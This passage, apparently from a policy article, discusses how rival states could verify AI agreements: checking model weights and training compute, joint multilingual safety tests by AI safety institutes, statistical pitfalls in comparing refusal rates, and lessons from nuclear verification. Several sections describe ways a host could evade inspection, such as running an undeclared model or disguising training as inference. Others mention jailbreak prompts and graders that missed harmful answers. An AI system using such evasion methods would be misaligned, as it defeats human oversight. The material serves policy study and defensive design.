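If the company uses the other model for only one request in 1,000, the chance of detecting it drops to 26 per cent. An untested model that the company keeps for a few government customers could easily escape notice.

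The comparison is also inexact. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same request, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to allow small differences, and a lightly retrained model might differ little enough to pass. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this variation.

The host can also leave requests out of the record or run the other model on servers it never declared. A dishonest inspector could try to copy the weights. The host probably fears this most, because a company can't get a stolen model back.

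Most outside testers can't verify which model weights they are testing. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through the online service, so it had to trust the company about which weights were running.

### Checking the computing power used in training

Some proposed rules apply above a compute threshold, an amount of computing beyond which a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such rules, notes that negotiators could define the threshold as a total number of operations or as a processing speed. They would also have to decide which chips to track.

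For a total, the host declares how many chips it used and for how long. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 per cent of that in training. If the host used 2,000 chips for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds, the total is:

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.18 million ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The inspector can compare this with the finished model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens should therefore need about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which fits the declaration. If the model turned out to have 140 billion parameters, training it on the same data should have taken about twice as many operations, and the host would need to explain the discrepancy.

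The inspector learns the size and timing of the host's projects from all this, and perhaps the location and security of its data centres. The host can cheat by hiding chips or disguising what they are doing. Training and inference (running a finished model for users) usually differ in power use and network traffic, so an inspector might tell them apart without seeing any code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a state could defeat this check by slowing training until the chips look as busy as they would during inference. Training would then need about twice the time or twice the chips. In the example, that means 120 days or 4,000 chips, and a determined government could manage either.

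Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a state that defeats one still has to worry about the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of their own work | The chip's supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
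| Sensors | Power meters show how hard the chips are working, and trusted computers repeat part of the work | Engineers have not solved all the technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Few may dare, or want, to report |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

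The plan covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Baker and colleagues are optimistic that engineers can solve the problems, but they think states could evade the technical layers until research is much further along. The human layers could start much sooner, but they would work least well in a country that punishes scientists for talking to foreigners.

These checks cannot verify every promise. After the November summit in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A test score or a chip count would not show whether an officer had thought about a target before approving it.

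### What the network of institutes has tested

The international network of AI safety institutes, to which neither China nor Russia belongs, has published three joint tests.

| Date | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A pilot on general knowledge, invented facts and several languages | The United States, Britain and Singapore led |
| February 2025 | Safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages | Singapore ran every language; Australia and Japan each repeated one |
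| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Singapore and Britain led; Australia, France, South Korea and the EU also ran tests |

The February test is the most useful for rivals because its main purpose was to improve the method. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how the institutes started with about 700 English prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and jailbreaks. The institutes translated the prompts into up to nine languages, and Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on them. A third model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language graded them again.

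On average, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The grading model often missed answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Its judgements differed from people's on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin.

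For the July test, the institutes used two grading models instead of one, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity part.

Taking part in a joint test doesn't necessarily let an institute check the result. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026) went through the records of all three tests to see who did what. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the July test, but the lead institute ran them. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running a model in any of the tests.

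This may be a sensible division of labour among allies. But a Chinese institute that received only a file of answers from Washington would have to trust that the answers came from the named model. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Rivals would have to insist on direct access.

The United States did not join the July test, and Adan and colleagues found no later test that the network had published. The network has instead been writing guidance. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the first document, which covers how to choose benchmarks and keep settings and scoring comparable. Canada's institute argues in a companion piece that testers should publish as much as they can but withhold dangerous material,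 such as cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks. Chinese and Russian institutes could follow most of this guidance without joining the network or its tests.

### Tests that both sides have run

Chinese and Western bodies already use some of the same tests, though separately. In December 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 that used CyBench's 40 hacking tasks. Shanghai AI Laboratory used CyBench in its July 2025 risk report. That report also covered two DeepSeek models, and the American institute published its own assessment of DeepSeek's models that September.

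The scores can't be compared with much confidence, because a model may solve more tasks with more attempts, more messages or better tools, and the testers did not agree on these in advance. A better comparison would take little effort. The two sides could download the same weights, agree on the tasks and settings, and publish their results on the same day, without having to reveal anything secret.

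Commercial rivals have come close to a regular arrangement for joint testing. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in August 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models. Rival governments should expect joint testing to be harder for them, because the companies work under the same laws and largely in the same language.

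### When two institutes disagree

Imagine that an American and a Chinese institute test whether the same downloaded model refuses harmful requests. Each uses its own random sample of 500. The model refuses 92 per cent of the American requests and 88 per cent of the Chinese ones. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one pair of samples to the next, is:

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

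The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 0.3 to 7.7 points. It narrowly excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If each institute had used only 200 requests, the interval would run from −1.9 to 9.9 points, and the results would be compatible with no difference.

So far the example assumes that both samples came from the same pool of requests. In practice, the Chinese institute would probably translate its requests into Mandarin, and a translated request may no longer test the same thing. In the network's February test, for example, one prompt tried to get a model to violate the copyright in *The Waste Land*. The Canadian testers, who handled Cantonese, judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that helped would have done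 nothing wrong.

Suppose translation makes 20 of the 500 requests harmless, and the model rightly answers them instead of refusing. The number of refusals falls from 460 to 440, which is the whole gap between 92 and 88 per cent. The measured gap has three parts:

measured gap = real difference in the model's behaviour + effect of translation + sampling error

A larger sample reduces only sampling error. With 5,000 requests each, the interval would be 2.8 to 5.2 points, and with 50,000 it would be 3.6 to 4.4. The interval narrows around 4 even though the model is equally cautious in both languages, so a larger test would only make the two governments more confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

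Grading errors can have the same effect. The 10.6 per cent disagreement that Vij and colleagues reported in Mandarin would have little effect on the measured refusal rate if the errors cancelled out. But if a grader wrongly counted 7.3 per cent of answers as compliance and 3.3 per cent as refusals, the measured rate would be 4 points too low.

Vij and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, not from the graders' opinions. This supports the graders' reliability, but poor translation of the requests could still have caused some of the differences.

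The institutes could separate the two effects by writing half of the requests in English and half in Mandarin, then translating each half into the other language. If m is the model's real weakness in Mandarin and t is the drop in score caused by translation, the English score is higher by m + t on requests that began in English. On requests that began in Mandarin, translation lowers the English score, so the gap is m − t. If the gaps are 4 points and 1 point, m is 2.5 and t is 1.5. This assumes that translation lowers scores equally in both directions, which bilingual reviewers could check on a sample.

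Using the same requests would also reduce the sampling error. Suppose both institutes use the same 500 requests, and the model refuses 22 of them only in the American test and two only in the Chinese test. The gap is still 4 points, but the interval narrows to between 2.1 and 5.9 points. But each side would then know the other's requests. Rivals could use shared requests to agree on their methods and keep private ones for the inspection itself.

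### Which subjects rivals could work on

Joint testing is one of several kinds of technical work that rivals might do together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compare four of these in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, with the United States and China as their main case. For each, they ask whether the work could make the most advanced AI more capable, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

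| Area | Example | Main concern | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much computing a training run used | A partner learns about chips and security, or hides a backdoor in the tool | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the standard for its own benefit | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build stronger models, or tampers with it | Harder |
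| Evaluations | A joint test of cyber offence | Methods for bringing out dangerous abilities help the rival | Harder |

Verification is a suitable area for rivals to cooperate in because it mostly confirms claims that a state has already made. Protocols are also suitable because they consist of common knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors by developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find faults in them.

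They ranked the subjects by risk and say they did not try to assess usefulness. Quite possibly, the safest subjects accomplish the least. The ranking also covers only research on verification methods, which is much less intrusive than using them. For example, two laboratories can design a power sensor together even if neither government would let a foreigner install one.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting evaluations with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. This advice suits Russia and China less well, because in both countries the state decides what counts as false on some political questions and tests companies' models against its answers. Americans and Russians would probably agree more easily on how to test a model's ability to attack an image classifier than on whether its account of the war in Ukraine is true.

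Washington and Beijing's planned exchange of testing methods would fall somewhere between protocols and evaluations. It would carry almost no risk if they only agreed on a common list of settings to report, but a lot if they demonstrated how to get the best hacking performance out of a model.

### What sanctioned institutes could contribute

ISP RAS would be useful for verification, even though it is absent from international meetings. Verification depends on software that neither side can secretly alter, and the institute has spent more than two decades finding faults in code. One unsolved problem that Baker and colleagues list is how to detect code and data that a state has designed to fake a repeat of its training run. The institute's work on planted flaws and poisoned data is closely related to this problem.

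Disguising training as inference is also a familiar problem, because it works the way an adversarial example does against an image classifier. An inspector's program classifies chip measurements as training or inference, and the host changes the measurements until the program gets the answer wrong. The Moscow centre and the Sharif University group in Tehran both study defences against such attacks. Neither has shown that its methods work on chip data, but they could test this on their own small clusters.

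Chinese institutes could help most with evaluations. Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses Britain's free testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested models in Mandarin without an institute from mainland China. A Chinese partner could have checked the translations and the grading.

American sanctions are the most obvious obstacle. An American university, or a professor acting alone, would need a licence for a joint test with ISP RAS. The Treasury's Russia regulations generally authorise official US government business, including work by contractors and grantees, so a federal inspector could probably take part without one. An agreement that relied on independent scientists would need a licence written for them. BAAI's listing would matter mainly if the Americans brought controlled equipment.

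Under the data-location rules in Russia's Federal Law 243-FZ, a foreign tester could still query a sovereign or national model over the internet, but an inspector who wanted to repeat requests on a jointly guarded cluster would probably have to build the cluster in Russia. This is inconvenient but workable, since nuclear inspectors also travel to the plants they inspect.

Secrecy is a bigger problem because it puts scientists in danger. In 2022 Russia made "confidential" cooperation with a foreign state a crime punishable by up to eight years in prison. In 2024 Russian courts sentenced Anatoly Maslov and Aleksandr Shiplyuk, specialists in hypersonic flight at an Academy institute in Novosibirsk, to 14 and 15 years for treason. Their colleagues had defended them in an open letter, saying that the institute checked its scientists' papers and talks for secrets before they shared them abroad.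 An engineer at ISP RAS could reasonably conclude that official permission offers little protection. China also widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data that bear on national security.

Any agreement would therefore have to name the participants, list what they may disclose, and commit both governments in writing not to prosecute them for disclosing it. Even then, few people in Moscow or Beijing would become whistleblowers, so the human layers in Baker and colleagues' plan would be weakest where outsiders have the least other information.

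ISP RAS and CAICT also depend on the states they would inspect, so foreign officials would have good reason to doubt either institute if it reported that its own country was keeping an agreement. American testers have a related but milder problem, since the American centre (CAISI) promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

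Verification requires each side to be able to repeat the other's work and publish any disagreement, but the institutes don't have to be neutral. A Russian institute inspecting an American company would have a strong incentive to look for violations, so the best arrangement may be for each state's experts to inspect the other's models. Both sides should approve the tools beforehand so that neither can blame them for an unwelcome result.

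### The nuclear laboratories

American and Soviet scientists faced a similar problem with underground nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited explosions to 150 kilotons, and each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from how much the ground shook. The rock under Nevada absorbs more of the shock than the rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, so anyone who applied the formula for Nevada to Semipalatinsk overestimated the Soviet explosions. As with translated questions, more measurements could not remove the error.

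The two countries dealt with this in 1988 through the Joint Verification Experiment. Each set off an explosion at its own site while scientists from the other country measured it from close by. They could then compare the direct measurement with the seismic estimate. The treaty came into force in 1990. Two institutes that run each other's questions on the same model would make the same kind of comparison.

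Some of these scientists became central to a much wider exchange. In February 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore visited their counterparts in the closed cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk. The American and Russian laboratories began joint experiments in basic physics. From 1994 they also worked to protect Russian nuclear material from theft, mostly with American funding.

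They later designed equipment that could confirm a container held weapons-grade plutonium without revealing anything else about it. A detector inside a sealed system took detailed measurements, but the inspector saw only a light that meant yes or no. A guarded cluster that reports only whether two answers match would apply the same idea to AI.

The exchanges also suggest that export controls don't necessarily prevent joint work between rivals. In 1997 the US Commerce Department put the laboratories in Sarov and Snezhinsk on its Entity List after they obtained American computers, but the cooperation continued. Both governments wanted it and had made legal arrangements for it. The exchanges lost most of their official support after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

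The nuclear scientists worked under better conditions than AI researchers do now. Russia in the early 1990s was short of money, and its government wanted better relations with Washington. Today Russia is at war and under sanctions, while China has money and is competing for the lead in AI. The nuclear scientists also had a treaty that set a numerical limit, whereas rival governments have not yet agreed on what test score counts as dangerous or on a maximum amount of computing.

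Plutonium is also easier to guard than model weights. It is scarce, heavy and radioactive, and an inspector can't copy it. Weights are a file, so one security failure during an inspection could give the rival the whole model. But AI secrets lose their value sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that what inspectors see could be obsolete within months or a couple of years, whereas a warhead design stays dangerous for decades. A host might therefore be more willing to let inspectors examine last year's model than this year's.

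The biggest difference from the nuclear laboratories is that the AI institutes do not control the leading models. Los Alamos and Sarov had designed their countries' weapons, so their scientists knew what to measure and could get permission to show it. Sberbank and Yandex make Russia's best-known models, and private companies make most of the leading models in America and China. ISP RAS could help design an inspection of GigaChat, but Sberbank would have to provide the weights and records. The companies would need to join the talks early so that the scientists don't settle on a method the companies would refuse.
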